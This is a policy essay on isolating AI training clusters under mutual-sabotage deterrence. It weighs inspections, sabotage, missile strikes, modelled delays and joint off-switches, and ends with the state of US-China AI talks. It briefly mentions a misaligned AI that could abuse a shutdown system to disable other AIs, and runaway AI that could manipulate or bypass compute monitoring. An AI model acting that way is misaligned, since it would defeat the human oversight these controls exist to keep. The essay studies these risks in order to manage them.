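If inspectors verified the cluster's layout, China would know how data got in and out and perhaps whether it could still interfere. Verifying the workload would reassure China more, because it would then know whether it had any reason to interfere. A cluster that is easy to sabotage may still be running an intelligence recursion, and a government that can't tell whether it is will want to keep its saboteurs ready.

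The recursion that supporters of MAIM fear might also be easier to detect than a secret training run. The AI systems doing the research would have to read, write code and plan experiments, all of which is inference. Taps around each small group of chips would record much of this work even if none of it left the building. A single tap at the edge of the cluster could miss nearly all of it.

Better records wouldn't resolve Abecassis's objection that AI will speed up AI research too gradually for a clear red line. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that a technical rule, such as a limit on computing power, may not capture what governments worry about. They also treat hidden data centers as a separate problem. Perfect records from one cluster wouldn't rule out the developer doing the dangerous work elsewhere.

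Inspectors also need to check the network's layout, because taps can record only the traffic that passes through them. The owner could use a hidden cable to bring in instructions for secret work or send out the results. Inspectors would have to begin with what they can already do, tracing cables and searching for transmitters, and add workload checks as the equipment became available. Until then, China could learn a good deal about the network but very little about the model.

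Workload checks also carry less risk for an owner, because it can keep its defenses against sabotage. To show that a cluster remains open to attack, it would have to leave a weakness for inspectors to find. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) envisages completely air-gapped data centers that send out only short, verifiable statements of compliance. A developer worried about theft could accept that arrangement more easily than an open network connection, and its rival would learn more from it. But if the statements suddenly stopped, the rival would have to decide what to do about a cluster it could no longer quietly sabotage.

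## What rivals could do once cyber sabotage is closed off

A government that can't get into a rival's cluster over a network could still strike it with missiles, but in *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that it might have few other options. They expect major AI projects, perhaps with state backing, to become much more secure than today's companies. Such projects could use large numbers of AI systems to fix software flaws, and AI-assisted surveillance to catch people who tamper with equipment. If projects came to resist both cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which the two researchers consider dangerously unstable.

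In their example of how a war could start, one state begins hiding its frontier AI work, and another wrongly concludes that a particular data center is training the most advanced model yet. To uphold deterrence, the second state fires missiles at the data center, risking nuclear escalation. If that state could sabotage the cluster through a cyberattack instead, the same mistake might only spoil an ordinary training run. An air gap removes this less dangerous option and, by hiding the work, makes the mistake more likely.

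### Options between hacking and missiles

An air gap alone doesn't create the situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear, because their argument assumes that projects resist every kind of sabotage. Insiders, altered equipment and poisoned imports can get past an air gap, and attackers can target the outside power supply without crossing it. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention insiders who tamper with the factories that make AI chips.

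Other options are slower. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes information operations that would inflame local anger about data centers and the electricity and water projects they need. China could also restrict exports of rare earths and other processed minerals, although American companies could probably replace these more easily than China could replace foreign chips. Such measures would mainly delay unfinished clusters, and there is little evidence about how well they would work.

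Most of these options suit a rival that starts preparing years in advance. A rival that discovers a dangerous project only weeks before it is finished may have to choose between missiles and repeated, visible attacks on the power supply. The escalation argument is therefore much stronger in a sudden crisis than over a long rivalry.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could become unstable even if some sabotage remained possible, because some states might lose access before others, or saboteurs might get in but do too little damage. They note that few cyberattacks have had a very large impact, even in wars involving leading cyber powers. If attacks on training clusters would have similarly limited effects, an air gap prevents less damage than its supporters and critics assume.

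They also don't conclude that states should abandon deterrence. A race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at all intellectual work, would also raise the risk of nuclear escalation. They say they can't determine which risk is greater.

### How much time missiles would buy

A quantitative model of strikes on AI chips suggests that missiles would delay superintelligence less than one might expect. The model starts with the effective computing power a developer would need to reach superintelligence. Effective computing power depends on algorithms as well as chips, so an algorithm that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles the effective computing power of every chip.

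The model combines a forecast of growth in computing power with data on existing clusters and an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. One assumption is that China's share of the world's AI computing power falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the attack. Removing the destroyed chips from the forecast shows how much later the developer would reach its target. Algorithms also improve more slowly because researchers have fewer chips for experiments.

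| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain | Little delay from hitting data centers alone; nearly ten times as much at best from hitting the supply chain, but only early on |
| Medium | Data centers and the supply chain together | Not much more delay at best, but later attacks remain useful |
| Maximal | 90 percent of existing computing power, then 90 percent of what the country adds each month, as well as the supply chain | The most effective of the three |

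An example with invented numbers shows why destroying data centers achieves little. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips is due to triple in a year, from 100 units to 300. If an attacker destroys 90 units at the start, the country still installs the 200 new ones it had planned and ends the year with 210, or 70 percent of its target. If the attacker also cuts the supply of new chips by 90 percent, the country ends the year with 30.

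Attacking the supply chain works best before most of the chips a developer will need have been made. But at that stage a government has little evidence that the project is dangerous. By the time there are powerful models as evidence, the developer already has most of the chips.

No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years in any of the scenarios. The attacker would also have to hit several dozen sites, some with several separate targets.

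The country under attack could recover part of the loss by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, its government gives the leading company 90 percent of the remaining computing power, and of everything built later, to use only for AI research. Suppose that company owned 25 of the country's 100 units of computing power and the attacker destroyed 70. The company would get 27 of the remaining 30, more than it had before the war. Pooling nearly cancels out the effect of a medium strike. After a lighter attack on the supply chain, such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, the leading American company might have more computing power than if nobody had attacked.

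These results assume that the defender keeps racing, that its government replaces any money frightened investors withdraw, and that AI speeds up AI research. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the delay could be longer. The model includes only lost computing power, so it leaves out strikes on researchers or power plants, the economic damage of a war, and retaliation. Pooling may also help less than it appears to, because a company can't easily train one model on chips scattered across a country, especially if it isolates each site.

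A delay of up to three years would matter, since Hendrycks and Khoja want little more than that from MAIM. But achieving it with missiles would mean attacking dozens of sites in a nuclear-armed country, which would then have strong reason to move its AI work into bunkers under military control. An inspection agreement would be hard to negotiate during such a delay.

The model's author also thinks a Chinese first strike would be almost infeasible, because China would have to hit more targets than the US would, with forces less able to reach them, and would damage the supply chain for the Nvidia chips it imports. If so, losing cyber sabotage may leave China with no good military option rather than push it to use missiles.

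### One building as a target

The draft SL5 standard keeps each weight enclave within a single facility, which leaves thieves fewer places and connections to attack but may also make the enclave an easier target for missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" that would gather AI chips in a desert compound, which satellites could easily see and a rival could attack before the project succeeded. They add that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles.

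The model's estimate of several dozen targets applies to an attacker that wants to hold back a whole country for years. Interrupting one training run may require destroying only the building that houses it. A government would find that easier to order than a campaign against dozens of sites, and could present it as a limited action while offering to negotiate. Building clusters far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would save lives if a strike came, but it might also make a government less reluctant to order one.

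The developer could store an encrypted copy of its latest checkpoint elsewhere, so that a missile would destroy the chips but not the training progress. The copy would give thieves a second target, and it is useful only if the developer has another cluster large enough to continue training. A spare frontier cluster would cost billions of dollars.

Burying the cluster would protect it from a strike without spreading the weights across several sites. But Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground construction would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult and expansion harder still, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. A developer that wants the cheapest protection against theft will therefore probably keep the cluster above ground in one place, where it is safer from hackers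 but more exposed to a strike. Many developers already concentrate their chips for commercial reasons, so the SL5 rule would add to an existing weakness.

### Accepting the lead or racing harder

A rival might decide to accept the other side's lead. It could doubt that superintelligence is near, or think it can stay close enough behind to avoid domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country might need a very large lead to dominate others, and they doubt that anyone could easily get one, partly because rivals can steal models and sabotage projects. Isolation makes both harder, so it gives a rival less reason to accept the lead.

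The leading state could try to reassure its rival in other ways. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the US could convince other countries that it wouldn't trample them even if its AI gave it the power to do so. Even a modest increase in the rival's confidence might be enough to keep it from starting a preventive war. But restraint is difficult to demonstrate when nobody else can see what is happening inside the cluster.

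A rival that isn't reassured might put more money and chips into its own project. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain why fear of disaster might not stop it. In a nuclear standoff, the model has a state strike first only if it values victory at more than

V* = (I + (1 − p)D) / p,

where p is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage if that fails, and I is a fixed cost of acting. If I is 10, p is one half and D is 1,000, the threshold is 1,020. Doubling D raises it to 2,020, so a more terrible war makes both sides more cautious.

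In the model of an AGI race, D has no effect on the threshold because a state that waits is just as exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rival's AI. The model assumes that the loser can't hit back and ends up with almost nothing. This fits isolated clusters better than networked ones, since a state that can sabotage the leader has less to fear from waiting.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less pessimistic because they think a state may gain no more from racing alone than from mutual restraint. They rank a race between both sides below those two outcomes, and being left behind last. A state that is certain its rival is holding back then gains nothing by racing. But with any doubt, racing looks better, because it leaves the state no worse off if the rival holds back and better off if the rival races. They think deterrence and cooperation can make an opponent less likely to race. An isolated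 cluster that permits no inspections would increase a rival's doubt.

Racing could also lead officials to accept very large risks. Hendrycks and colleagues think a government that feared defeat might tolerate a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of its AI. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

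China may not be able to race much harder. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, China has more reason to consider options other than racing.

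### Acting before isolation is complete

A state that expects to lose its access to a rival's clusters has an incentive to use that access while it can. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the rival is bidding for dominance, and that sabotage has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project today but only a 10 percent chance after isolation. Waiting to be sure would add 8 percentage points to the chance that it faces a bid it failed to stop, while acting now would carry an 80 percent chance of attacking a project that was no threat. A government that expected domination to end its independence might still prefer to act now.

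This kind of attack has been considered before. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so war isn't inevitable when a state is running out of time to stop a rival.

Rivals that acted early would more likely begin with spying and hacking. An intelligence agency about to lose its network access could copy whatever weights it could reach, plant malware, and recruit engineers before the developer tightened its vetting. It might have years to do this while the developer built its secure facilities. Sabotage and theft could therefore increase in the period before isolation. Developers could make the final switch to isolation faster, but rivals would then have less time to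 find out what it was for.

If a rival did choose force, attacking the supply chain early would be the better strategy under the model of strikes on chips. Much of that supply chain is in Taiwan, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

The US could try to deter early attacks by saying how it would respond. *AI Security Priorities* recommends credible commitments to penalties, such as economic sanctions, for stealing weights or attacking AI infrastructure. It proposes a detailed, mostly secret policy for officials and a short, deliberately less specific one for the public. Sanctions would let the US respond without using force, but they might not deter a rival that thought its survival was at stake.

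### Joint off-switches

The two states could also bargain. A rival might accept isolation if it had another way to stop a dangerous project. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly suggest joint off-switches, which would let states disable AI projects by agreement instead of by hacking them. One example would be a wire that carries only a stop signal into an isolated cluster.

An off-switch would be better than a software flaw in one respect, because the developer wouldn't learn how to close it from one use. If it were secure, criminals couldn't use it. But it would replace software flaws only as a way to shut down a cluster openly, not as a means of espionage, theft or covert sabotage.

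Much depends on who could trigger it. The table compares some possible rules for a switch covering one American and one Chinese cluster.

| Who can stop a cluster | Would it stop a bid for dominance? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Either state alone | Yes, if the rival notices in time | False alarms and blackmail |
| Only both states together | No, because the racing state would refuse | A useless switch that creates false confidence |
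| The UN Security Council | No, because either state could veto the decision | The same, with more delay |
| Nobody has to act, because the cluster stops unless both states keep renewing permission | Yes, once permission runs out | Either state can withhold permission over an unrelated dispute |

An owner can defeat an ordinary off-switch by cutting the wire to it. Under the last rule, cutting the connection would stop permission from arriving, and the power would shut off. The owner could still try to bypass the shutoff equipment, so inspectors would have to check it for tampering. They would also have to be confident that the owner had no secret cluster elsewhere.

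A switch that one state can use alone comes closest to replacing cyber sabotage but is also the easiest to abuse. China could threaten to halt American training during a dispute over Taiwan, or the US could do the same to China over trade. Barnett and Scher also worry about illegitimate power grabs, hackers, and a misaligned AI that might use the system to shut down other AIs. They suggest different levels of intervention, which could limit the damage. For example, one state might be able to pause a cluster on its own for three days while inspectors visited, but would need wider agreement for anything longer.

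Other proposals are meant for emergencies in which AI systems escape human control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends a "symmetric international off-switch" that the US, Britain, China and others could use to deactivate AI systems globally in such a case. States have a stronger common interest in this kind of shutdown, since the country that owns a runaway AI may also want it stopped. But the switch would be less effective if the AI could manipulate or bypass the systems that monitor computing power.

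An agreement wouldn't necessarily remove the threat of missiles. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, allows narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. Its reasoning is that some governments might wrongly see superintelligence as beneficial and ignore milder pressure. Under such a treaty, states could try an off-switch before bombing, and a government that disabled its switch would know it risked an airstrike.

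The leading state has the most to lose from giving its rival an off-switch, because the rival could then halt the more advanced project. Bessent said of the AI race in November 2026, "We must stay ahead," and President Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins," according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026). (SI, for "super intelligence," is the administration's name for AI.) A leader who believes this would need a strong reason to let China control the power supply of America's best cluster.

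Two such reasons could be avoiding a war and gaining a similar switch over Chinese clusters. Both are worth more to the US while its own clusters are still vulnerable. Once those clusters are isolated, China has less to offer in return for a switch, unless it can credibly threaten missile strikes. Supporters of an off-switch would therefore do better to negotiate before isolation is complete, while each side can still expect the other to interfere with its clusters without a switch.

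### The US-China dialogue

The US and China have started talking about AI, but not publicly about data centers, sabotage or off-switches. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to begin government talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither mentions any of those three topics.

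Bessent said in November that Washington wanted the United States and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command, and warn each other promptly of serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported a more general remark by Xi that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

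Even a clear promise about military decisions wouldn't limit what either country trains. Such arrangements can also lapse easily. In 2024 the American and Chinese governments held AI talks in Geneva, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed with the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

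The incident channel is the part of the new dialogue most relevant to isolated clusters. A government that suddenly disconnected a cluster to contain a dangerous model could use the channel to explain why before its rival assumed the worst, though the rival might not believe the explanation.
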